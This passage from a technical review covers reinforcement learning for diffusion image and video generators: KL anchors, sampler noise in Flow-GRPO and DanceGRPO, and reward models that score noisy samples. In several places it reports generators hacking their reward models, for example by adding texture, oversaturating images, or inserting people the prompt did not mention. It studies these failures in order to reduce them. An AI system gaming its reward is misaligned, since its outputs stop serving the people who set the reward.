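
GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a limit, or after a set number of steps. He and colleagues argue that a fixed reference holds the generator back once the generator has become better than it. But the formula for p* shows that resetting the reference weakens the penalty. If training reaches the optimum and restarts with that optimum as the reference, the exponential factor applies a second time, which has the same effect as halving β. After ten such rounds, a penalty of 0.04 restrains the generator no more than a penalty of 0.004 would have from the start. Real runs don't reach the optimum between resets, but the resets still weaken the penalty. Over a long run, protection therefore has to come mainly from detecting suspicious scores, which would miss a flaw that all three scorers share.

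Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, see long-term drift as the main danger and keep a fixed anchor. Their method begins with the rearranged formula for the optimum, R(x) = β·log( p*(x) / p_ref(x) ) + β·log Z. If Z were known, a developer could train the generator until the right-hand side matched the reward. Computing Z would require a sum over all possible images, but Z is the same for every image made from one prompt, so subtracting the group's average from both sides removes it. For the two bicycle scenes at β = 0.01, training would aim for a difference of 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 between the log-ratios, which corresponds to the same factor of 22,000 as before.

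A diffusion model can't easily supply those log-ratios either, so the method estimates them from how well each model removes noise added to the image. The reference model is updated during training, as in DiffusionNFT. To stop the generator and the reference from drifting away from the original model together, Zhu and colleagues add a separate KL penalty towards the original. They adjust its strength according to the reward, so that the generator can learn quickly at first but can't exploit flaws in the reward later. They report less reward hacking on preference scores that weren't used in training.

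GARDO loosens its anchor to the original model as the generator improves, while centered reward distillation keeps one in place to prevent the generator from exploiting the reward late in training. This difference reflects a disagreement about what the penalty is for. For He and colleagues, it corrects for unreliable scores. Zhu and colleagues use it to limit total drift, while Ye and colleagues use it to keep videos realistic and therefore measure it on data. GX-Chen and colleagues regard it as part of the definition of the target, with no special tendency to preserve variety. *SAGE*, a method for language models, keeps the anchor but reshapes it using the model's uncertainty to make less common lines of reasoning more likely.

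Bao and colleagues object that an anchor limits the reward to what the original model could reach. A counting test in *GARDO* gives some idea of how serious this limit is. After training on prompts for one to nine objects, He and colleagues asked for ten, which the original model got right 1% of the time. GRPO without a penalty got 28% right, and GARDO got 38%. With a fixed penalty, the generator scored 9% at β = 0.04 but 27% at β = 0.01, almost the same as with no penalty.

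## Noise left in the images that are scored

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO use a random sampler to collect training images and a deterministic one after training. The random sampler can leave grain in images that should be finished, which Wang and Yu traced to a small mismatch in its update rule. Users never receive these images, but training depends on their scores. Developers who repair a reward model or add a KL penalty usually assume that the scored images are the ones the generator makes in use, which is not quite true of these two methods.

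### How a random step overshoots

As before, the network's velocity v gives an estimate of the finished image, x̂_0 = x_t − t·v, and one of the pure noise, x̂_1 = x_t + (1 − t)·v. A deterministic step of size Δt simply mixes these two estimates again, with less noise:

x_next = (1 − (t − Δt))·x̂_0 + (t − Δt)·x̂_1

The amount of noise is now t − Δt, exactly as scheduled. The random sampler removes a little more of the predicted noise and adds fresh noise ε:

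x_next = (1 − (t − Δt))·x̂_0 + (t − Δt − σ²Δt/2t)·x̂_1 + σ√Δt·ε

Independent noises combine like the two short sides of a right triangle, so the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. When we square the coefficient of x̂_1, one of the resulting terms is −σ²Δt, which cancels the square of the fresh noise. Two other terms have nothing to cancel them, and the total noise level is

√( (t − Δt)² + (σΔt)²/t + (σ²Δt/2t)² )

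This is larger than t − Δt whenever σ is above zero. Both extra terms contain Δt², so they almost disappear when the steps are very small, but not in training, which uses only about ten larger steps.

The last of ten equal steps goes from t = 0.1 to 0 and should leave no noise in the image. With σ = 0.3, the step adds 0.3 × √0.1 = 0.095 of fresh noise. To compensate, it removes an extra 0.045 of the predicted noise, but the ordinary part of the step has already removed all of that, so the extra removal leaves a faint negative copy of it. The fresh noise and the negative copy combine to √(0.095² + 0.045²) = 0.105.

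The two methods choose σ differently. DanceGRPO keeps it constant, at 0.3 by default. Flow-GRPO uses σ = η·√(t/(1 − t)), where η is usually 0.7, so the kicks get weaker as the image clears. If a sample is on schedule until its last step, the formula gives these amounts of leftover noise:

| Number of equal steps | Last step starts at | Flow-GRPO, η = 0.7 | DanceGRPO, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.218 | 0.157 |
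| 10 | 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.105 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.046 |

These figures are rough because real schedules space their steps unevenly, but more steps clearly help Flow-GRPO much more than DanceGRPO. With a constant σ, the compensating term stays at about σ²/2 however short the last step is.

Flow-GRPO's errors are larger at the start of generation than later. A step meant to reduce the noise level from 0.9 to 0.8 ends at about 0.87 under its rule and at 0.801 under DanceGRPO's. Later steps can remove some of the excess noise. But the network receives the scheduled noise level as an input, so the sample it gets is noisier than those it trained on at that level. Wang and Yu argue that the network then predicts the wrong velocities and the excess accumulates.

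### What the released code does

Whether this noise reaches the reward model depends partly on the code. ByteDance (2026) adapted Flow-GRPO's sampler for verl-omni, an open training library, and included three update rules. The Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO rules add fresh noise at every step, including the last. With the third rule, Wang and Yu's replacement, the fresh noise falls to zero at the last step.

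Developers can still avoid the problem by making only some steps random. The recipe in verl-omni's *DanceGRPO Trainer* uses a window of two random steps per video, with σ = 1.2. If the window included a last step starting at 0.1, the leftover noise would be 0.81, and the video would contain nearly as much noise as picture. Presumably the window is not normally near the end.

MindSpeed-MM, a library for Huawei's Ascend processors, has a version of DanceGRPO for the FLUX image generator. In this code, from ByteDance (2025), the reward model scores the network's estimate of the clean image, which the last step computes before adding fresh noise, rather than that step's output. The code also leaves the last step out of the training update. The 0.105 in the example would therefore never affect a score, although excess noise from earlier steps still could.

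Flow-GRPO-Fast, a later variant of Flow-GRPO, also finishes its images without adding noise. It generates an image deterministically up to a randomly chosen step, then adds noise there to create a group of different images. When noise was added at two steps, training on PickScore went slightly better than with ordinary Flow-GRPO, and when it was added at one, training went slightly worse. Liu and colleagues designed the variant to save computing time, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cleaner images. They now also recommend Wang and Yu's sampler in the instructions for their code.

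### Replacing noise instead of adding it

Adding less random noise during sampling would reduce the noise left in the images, but the images in a group would then hardly differ, leaving little for GRPO to compare. In Wang and Yu's text-rendering runs, training did not work properly with either the old sampler or the new one at η = 0.1, and both gave their best results at 0.7.

Their solution, coefficients-preserving sampling (CPS), keeps the randomness but ties it to the noise that should remain after the step. If s = t − Δt is the scheduled level, the update is

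x_next = (1 − s)·x̂_0 + s·cos(ηπ/2)·x̂_1 + s·sin(ηπ/2)·ε

The step replaces part of the predicted noise with new noise. Since cos² + sin² = 1, the two parts combine to exactly s for any η. At s = 0.5 and η = 0.7, the step keeps 0.227 of the predicted noise and adds 0.446 of new noise, and √(0.227² + 0.446²) = 0.5. The finished image also has the right coefficient, 1 − s. On the last step s is zero, so both noise terms vanish.

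The idea comes from DDIM, an older sampler for diffusion models that can also replace old noise with new noise. Wang and Yu applied the same check to two other random samplers. The first-order random version of DPM-Solver adds too much noise, but the same version of its successor, DPM-Solver++, keeps the noise at the scheduled level.

They also describe a smaller fix that stays closer to the original update rule. It sets σ = η·(t − Δt), so the noise added at each step falls to zero by the last step, and it changes the compensating term's divisor from 2t to 2(t − Δt). With η = 1 and ten steps, each step adds an error of only about 0.1% to the scheduled noise.

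Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, arrived at nearly the same sampler. Their main subject is how to credit individual steps, but they also noticed that Flow-GRPO's training images were visibly worse than its deterministic ones. Their update has the same form as CPS, with fresh noise of strength

η·(t − Δt)·√(1 − t)

The paper describes the noise added during sampling as strongest at t = 1, but the printed formula gives zero there and peaks near t = 2/3 when the steps are small. The first step would then be deterministic, and because all images in a group start from the same noise, they would still be identical after it. This is odd in a paper that stresses the importance of early steps, so the formula may contain a misprint.

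The two papers also disagree about which sampler is the approximation. Savani and colleagues treat the original rule's coefficients as exact and the DDIM form as a close substitute that happens to give better images. Wang and Yu treat the original rule as an approximation that is valid only when the steps are very small. A simple case favours Wang and Yu. If the network predicted the finished image and the noise perfectly, CPS would give the correct mixture at any step size, but the original rule would still overshoot the noise level. Real predictions are averages over many possible images, so neither rule is exact in practice, but CPS doesn't add its own error to the noise level.

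### What cleaner samples improved

Wang and Yu took the Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO code and changed the sampler and the formula for each step's probability. They tested the trained generators with deterministic sampling, so any difference in the results comes from what the generators learned. The GenEval runs in the table include a KL penalty:

| Training reward | Generator | Before training | Original sampler | CPS |
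|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Text rendering | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.579 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| PickScore | FLUX.1-schnell | 21.86 | 23.39 | 23.78 |
| PickScore | FLUX.1-dev | 22.06 | 23.90 | 24.25 |
| HPSv2 | FLUX.1 | 0.304 | 0.364 | 0.377 |

The original sampler is DanceGRPO's for HPSv2 and Flow-GRPO's for the other rewards. With the preference rewards, CPS increased the gain from training by 19% to 25%. With GenEval and text rendering, which rely on an object detector and a text reader, CPS mainly sped up training, and the final score stayed about the same.

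This fits the idea that grain matters more to a preference scorer. A little grain doesn't change how many cups are in a picture, but it does affect how attractive the picture looks. However, the experiments also differ in other ways. The GenEval runs used ten steps and η = 0.7, while the PickScore runs used four or six steps and η = 0.9. With four equal steps, η = 0.9 would leave 0.29 of noise after the last step, compared with 0.079 for the GenEval runs. The preference tests therefore combined a more sensitive reward with much noisier images. GenEval and text rendering scores were also close to their maximum, so they had little room to improve.

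CPS may train faster partly because it calculates log-probabilities differently, not only because its images are cleaner. Flow-GRPO's log-probability for a step divides the squared distance from the mean by 2σ². CPS omits this division because σ reaches zero at the end of sampling. When Wang and Yu made the same change to ordinary Flow-GRPO, training sped up at first but finished at about the same level. The change is therefore a less likely explanation for CPS's higher final PickScore.

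The cause of the HPSv2 result is also unclear. If the DanceGRPO code they used scored the clean estimate, as the MindSpeed-MM version does, noise from the last step can't have caused the difference. Either excess noise from earlier steps or the strength of the randomness, which they set separately for each sampler, might have caused it.

Savani and colleagues provide some independent support. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ten steps and found that their cleaner sampler substantially improved both ordinary Flow-GRPO and their own version of it. Their results are reward curves, so it is still unclear whether people would prefer the images.

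A better training signal can also help a generator exploit its reward. Wang and Yu acknowledge that images with higher scores weren't always better. Many had too much detail, which they describe as a way of hacking the reward model. PickScore in particular encouraged added texture. This texture appeared in deterministically sampled images, so the generator had learned to draw it, and it can't be grain left by the random sampler.

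Cleaner samples didn't prevent training collapse either. Wang and Yu report serious degradation or collapse on GenEval with both samplers when training without the KL penalty, but they don't describe what the failed images looked like. They still list scores of 0.95 for Flow-GRPO and 0.94 for CPS without the penalty, presumably from checkpoints saved before the failure.

### Why crude images can be good enough

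Flow-GRPO's own experiments seem to suggest the opposite. Liu and colleagues generated training images in 10 steps instead of 40, which made training more than four times faster. Using fewer steps makes images cruder because each deterministic step is less accurate and the random sampler leaves more noise. In the table above, this change raises Flow-GRPO's leftover noise from 0.019 to 0.079. Yet the trained generator worked well when they tested it with 40 steps.

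They explain that GRPO depends on relative preferences within a group, so a training image doesn't have to look good as long as it can be compared with the others. Because GRPO normalises scores within each group, grain doesn't affect the advantages if it lowers every score equally or shrinks every difference between scores by the same factor.

Grain does change the update if it costs some images more than others. In the earlier example of four bicycle pictures, suppose image A has a large, smooth sky on which grain is easy to see, and loses 0.18, while the other three lose 0.05 each:

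| Image | Clean score | Clean advantage | Grainy score | Grainy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | +1.57 | 0.43 | +0.41 |
| B | 0.51 | +0.14 | 0.46 | +1.40 |
| C | 0.45 | −0.71 | 0.40 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.43 | −1.00 | 0.38 | −1.24 |

Image B now scores highest in the group, and the update mostly reinforces the steps that made it. If this happened in every group, the generator would learn to avoid smooth skies, even though the images it samples deterministically have no grain to spoil those skies.

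Leftover noise becomes harmful when it changes the ranking of images within a group. GRPO also uses the distances between scores, so noise can alter the update even when the ranking stays the same, but the best images still get the most reinforcement. This reconciles the two findings. Going from 40 steps to 10 saved a lot of computing time and apparently left most rankings unchanged. With four to six steps, larger random perturbations and a preference scorer, the noise probably did change some of them.

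Liu and colleagues also found that too much noise lowered image quality so far that the reward dropped to zero and training failed. If every image in a group scores zero, the images can't be ranked and every advantage is zero.

The evidence for the condition is indirect, because Wang and Yu infer from noisy images and training results that rankings changed, and don't count how often it happened. A direct test would take fairly little compute. A researcher could take a group of samples just before the last step, finish each one with and without the random noise, score both versions, and count how often the order changes. The result would depend on the reward model, the prompts and the amount of noise, so a schedule that works when the reward is for counting cups correctly might be too short when the reward is for beauty.

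### Smaller kicks for video

The problem may be worse for video, where noise can make objects jitter from frame to frame. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (Zheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) corrects a different part of Flow-GRPO's calculation. It aims to add random noise in a way that keeps samples close to the "manifold", the set of valid videos that the original generator can produce.

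Flow-GRPO sets the size of a kick from the value of σ at the start of a step. But its σ falls as the noise level falls, so this value is too high for the rest of the step. Zheng and colleagues add up σ² over the whole step instead. For a step from noise level t to s, the variance of the fresh noise becomes

η²·[ log( (1 − s)/(1 − t) ) − (t − s) ]

For a step from 0.9 to 0.8 with η = 0.7, the correction lowers the fresh noise from 0.66 to 0.54. On a last step from 0.1 to 0, it would reduce but not eliminate the total leftover noise, from 0.079 to about 0.053. CPS would leave none, because it sets the amount of fresh noise based on how much noise should remain after the step.

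Their full method, SAGE-GRPO (unrelated to the language-model method SAGE), has two other parts. The first evens out the size of the updates across steps. Without it, the late steps dominate training, because they have little randomness and a given change in the network's prediction therefore alters their probability more. The second part is a pair of KL penalties. One penalizes the generator for moving away from a checkpoint that they renew at regular intervals, and the other for moving away from its own state one update earlier.

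They trained HunyuanVideo 1.5 with VideoAlign, a reward model that scores visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. One set of runs weighted the three scores equally, and another halved the weights of visual quality and motion. The figures are the sum of the three scores, which was 0.065 for the untrained generator:

| Method | Equal weights | More weight on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
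| DanceGRPO, no KL penalty | 0.277 | −0.217 |
| Flow-GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.273 | 0.477 |
| CPS, no KL penalty | 0.634 | 0.369 |
| SAGE-GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.486 | −0.122 |
| SAGE-GRPO, both penalties | 0.217 | 0.807 |

The complete method had the highest score in the second setting. The rows without a penalty are more relevant to the sampler and don't show a consistent advantage for the corrected noise. CPS beat SAGE-GRPO in both settings, and in the second, SAGE-GRPO ended below the untrained generator. The methods rank so differently in the two settings that a single result in each can't establish which sampler is best.

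Zheng and colleagues also asked 29 people to compare videos for 32 prompts. People preferred SAGE-GRPO to CPS in 80% of comparisons on visual quality, 71% on motion and 68% on agreement with the prompt, and they preferred it to Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO by larger margins. The comparisons used the setting in which the complete method had scored highest, and they don't separate the effect of the smaller noise injections from the effects of the evened-out updates or the moving anchors.

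## Scoring images before they are finished

A half-finished sample contains noise by design, unlike a finished image, where grain is a fault of the sampler. Developers would like to score half-finished samples because a single score at the end gives little information about the individual steps. GRPO, for instance, reinforces every step of a successful image equally, including any that made it worse.

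Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, measured how much each step contributes. They stopped the random sampler after each step, finished the image with the deterministic sampler, and scored the result. If the score is 0.52 when the randomness stops just before a step and 0.55 when it stops just after, that step contributed 0.03. On most paths the score rose and fell repeatedly. In two of their examples, a step lowered the score but the finished image still scored well, so Flow-GRPO would have reinforced the harmful step. Their method uses these differences as rewards and gives a larger reward or penalty to a step that reverses the trend.

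Finishing every intermediate sample takes a lot of compute. With ten steps, it requires 45 network runs on top of the original ten, and the reward model has to score eleven images instead of one. Scoring the unfinished samples directly would take much less compute, but most reward models were trained only on finished images.

### Guessing the finished image

The usual shortcut is to estimate the finished image in one step, as x_t − t·v, and score the estimate. But many different images could follow from the same noisy sample, and the estimate is roughly their average.

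Suppose one pixel will end up either black (−1) or white (+1), with equal chances, and its current value is 0.5. The best possible estimate under a squared-error loss is tanh( (1 − t)·x_t / t² ), which gives:

| Noise level t | Chance that the pixel ends up white | One-step estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | almost 100% | 1.00 |

At a noise level of 0.9, the estimate is a mid-grey that the finished pixel will never have, so its score can be too low or too high, depending on the reward. With a reward of x², which favours strong contrast, the estimate scores 0.004, but the finished pixel will score 1 whichever value it takes. With a reward of 1 − x², which favours smoothness, the estimate scores 0.996, but the finished pixel will score 0.

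Training requires the value function, E[ r(x_0) | x_t ], which is the average score of the images that could result from x_t. The shortcut instead scores the average of those images, r( E[ x_0 | x_t ] ). The two are always equal if the reward is linear, but reward models are not linear. The difference, called the Jensen gap, shrinks as noise is removed and fewer final images remain possible.

Large shapes become clear well before single pixels do, because independent noise averages out over many pixels. At t = 0.9, a patch of 1,000 pixels that will all turn out the same colour has an average signal of ±0.1, while averaging reduces the noise to 0.9/√1,000 ≈ 0.028. So a half-finished sample can contain good evidence about composition even when its details are unreadable.

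### Why gradient training keeps to the last steps

Methods that pass the reward's gradient back to the generator benefit from scoring images near the end of sampling. The one-step estimate is accurate there, and the gradient passes back through few steps, so it is less likely to explode. In the ReFL runs in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, the gradient came from one of the last ten of 40 steps.

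By the late steps the composition is already settled, so the reward mainly changes colour, brightness, texture and sharpness. Training on these steps may also alter the composition indirectly, because the same weights handle every noise level, but the reward doesn't control that change.

Some of the best-known biases of preference scorers involve colour and texture. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple images and ImageReward favours overexposed areas. A generator can pick up all three biases in the last few steps.

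Shen and colleagues tested this by training on PickScore at the noisiest quarter of noise levels (the early steps), the cleanest quarter (the late steps), or all of them. For 200 prompts, annotators saw one image from each version and marked the worst as hacked if it looked oversaturated, too smooth or short of detail. The rate of hacked images was much higher with training only on late steps, and still considerable with training on all steps. Annotators only compared the three versions with each other, so the test doesn't establish that early training is safe. They also judged only faults of colour and texture, so the test would miss a badly chosen composition.

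### Reaching the early steps with known noise

To train the early steps, Shen and colleagues avoid the blurry estimate by using noise they already know. Their procedure, Direct-Align, generates a finished image x_0 and mixes in noise ε at level t. Since ε is known, subtracting it would recover x_0 exactly, but then the network would have played no part and there would be nothing to train. They therefore let the network remove a small amount δ of the noise and subtract the rest themselves:

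( x_t − δ·ε_θ − (t − δ)·ε ) / (1 − t)

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. Substituting the definition of x_t turns this into

x_0 + δ·(ε − ε_θ) / (1 − t)

so the reward model scores the original image plus a small multiple of the network's error. At t = 0.95 with δ = 0.025, that multiple is 0.5. The ordinary one-step estimate corresponds to δ = t, which makes the multiple 19.

The result is sharp because most of it is copied from an existing image. Its score therefore applies to that one image and doesn't estimate the average over everything the noisy sample could have become. Chen and colleagues say they adopted the same technique for D²-Align, but their published formula subtracts the network's full noise prediction, which gives the ordinary estimate.

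The complete method, SRPO, also changes the reward. It scores each image twice with the same reward model, once with a wanted quality such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and uses the difference between the two scores as the reward. If the reward model adds 0.05 for reddish colours regardless of the prompt, the subtraction removes that 0.05.

Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Trained annotators then rated images for 500 prompts, with five people rating each prompt. The last three columns give the share of images rated excellent:

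| Training | HPS score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

Direct-Align applied the reward to the early steps, yet people rated its images as less realistic than those from the generator before post-training. The large improvement came only with the relative reward, without any rise in the ordinary HPS score. Changing what the reward measured therefore seems to have mattered more than covering the full path, despite the emphasis in the paper's title. SRPO also took only 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO.

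### A judge that allows for noise

Direct-Align needs a finished image before it can begin, but a reward model that accepts noisy input does not. A diffusion network is the natural starting point for such a model because it has already learned to extract information from noisy samples.

DiNa-LRM, the reward model of Liu, Yang and colleagues, uses the first 12 layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, followed by a small scoring network. They trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons. For each pair they chose a random noise level, added the same noise to both images, and kept the original label. At high noise the label may no longer be recoverable from what is left of the images, so they made the assumed uncertainty of each comparison grow with the noise:

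P(i preferred to j) = Φ( (r_i − r_j) / √(2·s²) ), with s² = 2t² + 0.01

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A lead of 0.5 implies a preference probability of 99.98% at t = 0, 73% at t = 0.4 and 62% at t = 0.8. When two scores are equal, a training pair at t = 0.8 also changes them only about an eleventh as strongly as a pair at t = 0, so unreadable pairs do less damage.

The raw scores aren't on the same scale at every noise level, so a higher score later in generation doesn't by itself show that the image has improved. The preferred image's average lead rose from 0.27 near t = 0 to 1.41 at t = 0.8, but it fell from 1.87 to 0.87 when divided by the assumed uncertainty.

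Across four test sets, DiNa-LRM agreed with human choices 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.8% for HPSv3 and 61.7% for an older diffusion-based reward model. A version trained only on clean images reached 64.9%. Training at all noise levels with a fixed uncertainty raised this to 70.7%, and the formula above added another 0.8 points. DiNa-LRM is most accurate at noise levels between about 0.3 and 0.7, so Liu, Yang and colleagues add noise to finished images before scoring them.

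DiNa-LRM scores latents directly, so a ReFL update with it needed about half as much memory as one with HPSv3. PickScore, which was not used in training, also rose faster over 150 updates with DiNa-LRM as the reward.

### Averaging scores instead of images

Go, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, reuse an existing reward model instead of training one on human choices. Their StitchVM joins the early layers of a diffusion network to the later layers of the reward model, in two stages:

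1. Feed noisy samples to the diffusion network and the matching clean images to the reward model. For many pairs of layers, fit the linear map that best turns the diffusion network's features into the reward model's features, and join the two networks where the fit is closest.
2. Train the joint and the remaining reward layers so that the output V(x_t) for a noisy sample matches the original reward model's score for the clean image, by minimising ( V(x_t) − r(x_0) )².

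The second stage needs images but no human labels. Its squared error again trains the network to predict an average, but now of scores instead of images. This average is the value function that the one-step estimate gets wrong. For the earlier pixel at t = 0.9, if both outcomes score 1, every training target is 1, and so is the ideal output. If white scores 1 and black scores 0, the ideal output is 0.53, the chance of white.

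Building a StitchVM took about 10 GPU-hours for images of 512 by 512 pixels. Go and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two rewards together, HPSv2 and a version of CLIP. With StitchVM, they could stop generation at a random point and score the unfinished sample. PickScore and GenEval were not part of the training:

| Training | GPU-hours | HPSv2 | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
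| DRaFT, last step | 128 | 0.308 | 22.65 | 0.53 |
| DRaFT, last step, with StitchVM | 95 | 0.348 | 23.06 | 0.69 |
| DRaFT, last three steps | 128 | 0.329 | 21.36 | 0.66 |
| DRaFT, last three steps, with StitchVM | 100 | 0.347 | 23.13 | 0.71 |
| DiffusionNFT | 192 | 0.347 | 22.98 | 0.67 |
| DiffusionNFT with StitchVM | 85 | 0.347 | 23.06 | 0.68 |

DRaFT improved on every measure, while DiffusionNFT mainly became faster. This makes sense because DiffusionNFT already trains the network at random noise levels, so it had less to gain from access to early steps. GenEval scores depend on composition, so DRaFT's higher score is good evidence that late-step training had been limiting it. All of these measures are automatic, and people might judge the images differently.

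### Reading the score from the generator

*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) scores images using information from the generator as it works. It adds 32 learnable tokens, called registers, to a frozen diffusion network. In each of the first 12 layers, the registers collect information from the image and text tokens through attention. No information passes back to those tokens, so the generator's predictions don't change. A small network then turns the registers into a score. *DeFlowCritic* (2026) also uses learnable tokens, but combines them with small trainable adapters inside the diffusion network.

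Feng and colleagues trained the registers to reproduce how HPSv3 and ImageReward rank finished images, using DiNa-LRM's rule for uncertainty. The output preserves a ranking but, unlike StitchVM's, isn't a calibrated estimate of the final score. On 800 images, its rank correlation with the final scores was between 0.76 and 0.83, even at t = 0.8.

The published accuracies allow a rough comparison of the three designs. Each figure is the percentage of human choices predicted correctly, and guessing would give 50%:

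| Reward model | Noise level | HPSv2 test pairs | ImageReward test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 0 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| StitchVM, from HPSv3 | 0.5 | 84.5 | 67.6 |
| StitchVM, from HPSv3 | 0.75 | 80.9 | 64.2 |
| StitchVM, from HPSv3 | 0.9 | 75.7 | 59.7 |
| DiNa-LRM | 0.4 | 82.1 | 60.3 |
| DiNa-LRM | 0.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Registers | 0.8 | 78.1 | 63.1 |

Half the noise barely reduces StitchVM's accuracy. At t = 0.8, the registers score higher than DiNa-LRM on one of these test sets and slightly lower on the other, though over four test sets they averaged 68.3% against 66.5%. StitchVM's results on either side of that noise level suggest that it would do about as well as the registers. All of these tests add noise to finished images. Samples produced during generation may differ from these noised images, especially after training has changed the generator.

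For training, Feng and colleagues turn the registers' score into a target for each step:

target = x_ref + α·d·g

Here x_ref is where the original model's step would lead, d is the size of that step, and g is the unit vector in the direction that raises the score fastest. With α = 0.4, the target is shifted from x_ref by 40% of the step's length. Below a noise level of 0.2, α is zero, which leaves fine detail alone. The generator learns to hit these targets along its own paths. It reached the same HPSv3 score as Flow-GRPO with between 1/33 and 1/14 of the GPU time.

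They compared the result with other methods that also trained on HPSv3. MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA are automatic measures of image quality that played no part in training:

| Training | SD3 Medium: HPSv3 | MUSIQ | CLIP-IQA | FLUX.1-dev: HPSv3 | MUSIQ | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.55 | 73.2 | 0.694 | 9.89 | 72.9 | 0.669 |
| ReFL | 10.84 | 67.0 | 0.512 | 12.00 | 56.8 | 0.428 |
| AlignProp | 11.20 | 68.1 | 0.580 | 11.83 | 59.4 | 0.481 |
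| Flow-GRPO | 10.26 | 74.3 | 0.692 | 12.06 | 75.9 | 0.697 |
| Registers | 11.57 | 74.9 | 0.726 | 12.38 | 74.4 | 0.648 |

ReFL and AlignProp raised the score but clearly reduced image quality. The registers mostly avoided this, but so did Flow-GRPO, which scores only finished images, so early scoring isn't necessary to preserve quality. The registers' training also limits how far each step can depart from the original model and leaves the last steps unchanged, and either precaution could explain the better images.

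### Choosing among half-finished videos

Early scores are especially valuable for video, where every discarded attempt takes a lot of compute. Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, object that the usual video reward models need almost finished videos, although the early steps establish a video's basic attributes. During training, they use a video generator as a reward model that tolerates noise. When Feng and colleagues rebuilt that reward model for images, it averaged 63.9% at t = 0.8, a few points below DiNa-LRM.

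*LatSearch* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses early scores to choose between videos, without changing the generator's weights. It sets the training target for a half-finished sample by multiplying the finished video's score by the sample's similarity to that video, on a scale from 0 to 1. A sample with a similarity of 0.7 to a video that scored 0.8 gets a target of 0.56. This is a rule of thumb and doesn't estimate the average final score, but it worked better in the paper's search than giving every step the full score.

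The search starts six versions of a video from slightly different noise and scores them after steps 10, 15 and 20 of 50. After each scoring, it randomly draws the versions to continue, with better odds for higher scores. After the last round, it finishes only the version with the best record. Zhao and colleagues added the randomness because the reward model may be wrong, and it improved results by 0.4 points over always keeping the highest-scoring versions.

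With Wan2.1-1.3B, the search raised the VBench-2.0 average from 51.9 to 53.8 and took 2.4 times as long as generating one video. With a different sampler, the search reached 55.3, about the same as a competing search that took nearly five times as long. The untrained baseline of 51.9 didn't use that sampler, so some of the gain to 55.3 may come from the sampler.

Choosing the best of six videos puts much less optimisation pressure on the reward model than training does. Picking the best of n outputs is roughly like optimising to a KL divergence of ln n, which gives at most 1.8 for six videos. The generator also doesn't learn from the choice, so a mistake affects only one video.

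### Does tolerance to noise prevent hacking?

Scoring unfinished images should plausibly reduce reward hacking. Noise hides fine detail, so a reward model scoring a noisy sample should respond less to the tiny pixel changes that Kim and Sim worry about. Shen and colleagues found a lower rate of hacked images when they trained only on early steps, which fits this explanation.

But noise doesn't hide a bias about what belongs in a picture. StitchVM and the registers learn to reproduce the scores of existing reward models, so they will also reproduce those models' preferences. StitchVM's averages come from a fixed collection of images, and they become less relevant as training makes the generator's images less like those in the collection. A generator can also exploit a fixed latent reward model quickly, and did so within a few hundred updates in experiments by Su and colleagues.

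The clearest evidence comes from a longer run in which Liu, Yang and colleagues used DiNa-LRM to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO-Fast, optimising only the first three steps of each image. At first DiNa-LRM's score and PickScore rose together. Later PickScore stalled or fell, and by training step 780 the generator was adding people the prompts didn't mention and drifting towards an anime style. Training the late steps could hardly have put a person into an empty landscape. This is only one run, but it suggests that training the early steps allows new kinds of reward hacking that change the picture's content as well as its finish.

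A reward model that works on latents never scores the decoded picture. Liu, Yang and colleagues warn that it may therefore also miss pixel-level artifacts, which training could then amplify. They found that a KL penalty and tighter clipping delayed reward hacking in Flow-GRPO, and that continuing the original training did the same in ReFL. They also recommend adding a separate reward for matching the prompt, since DiNa-LRM tends to score an attractive picture above one that matches the prompt.

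## How much error in the reward learning can survive

Every reward model described so far makes mistakes, yet training with many of them improved the images. Researchers who train language models on mathematics and code have studied how much error training can tolerate, because a program can usually check the answers in those fields. They add known errors to correct rewards and see what the model learns. Some concluded that training tolerates a lot of error and others that it tolerates none, largely because they added different kinds of error.

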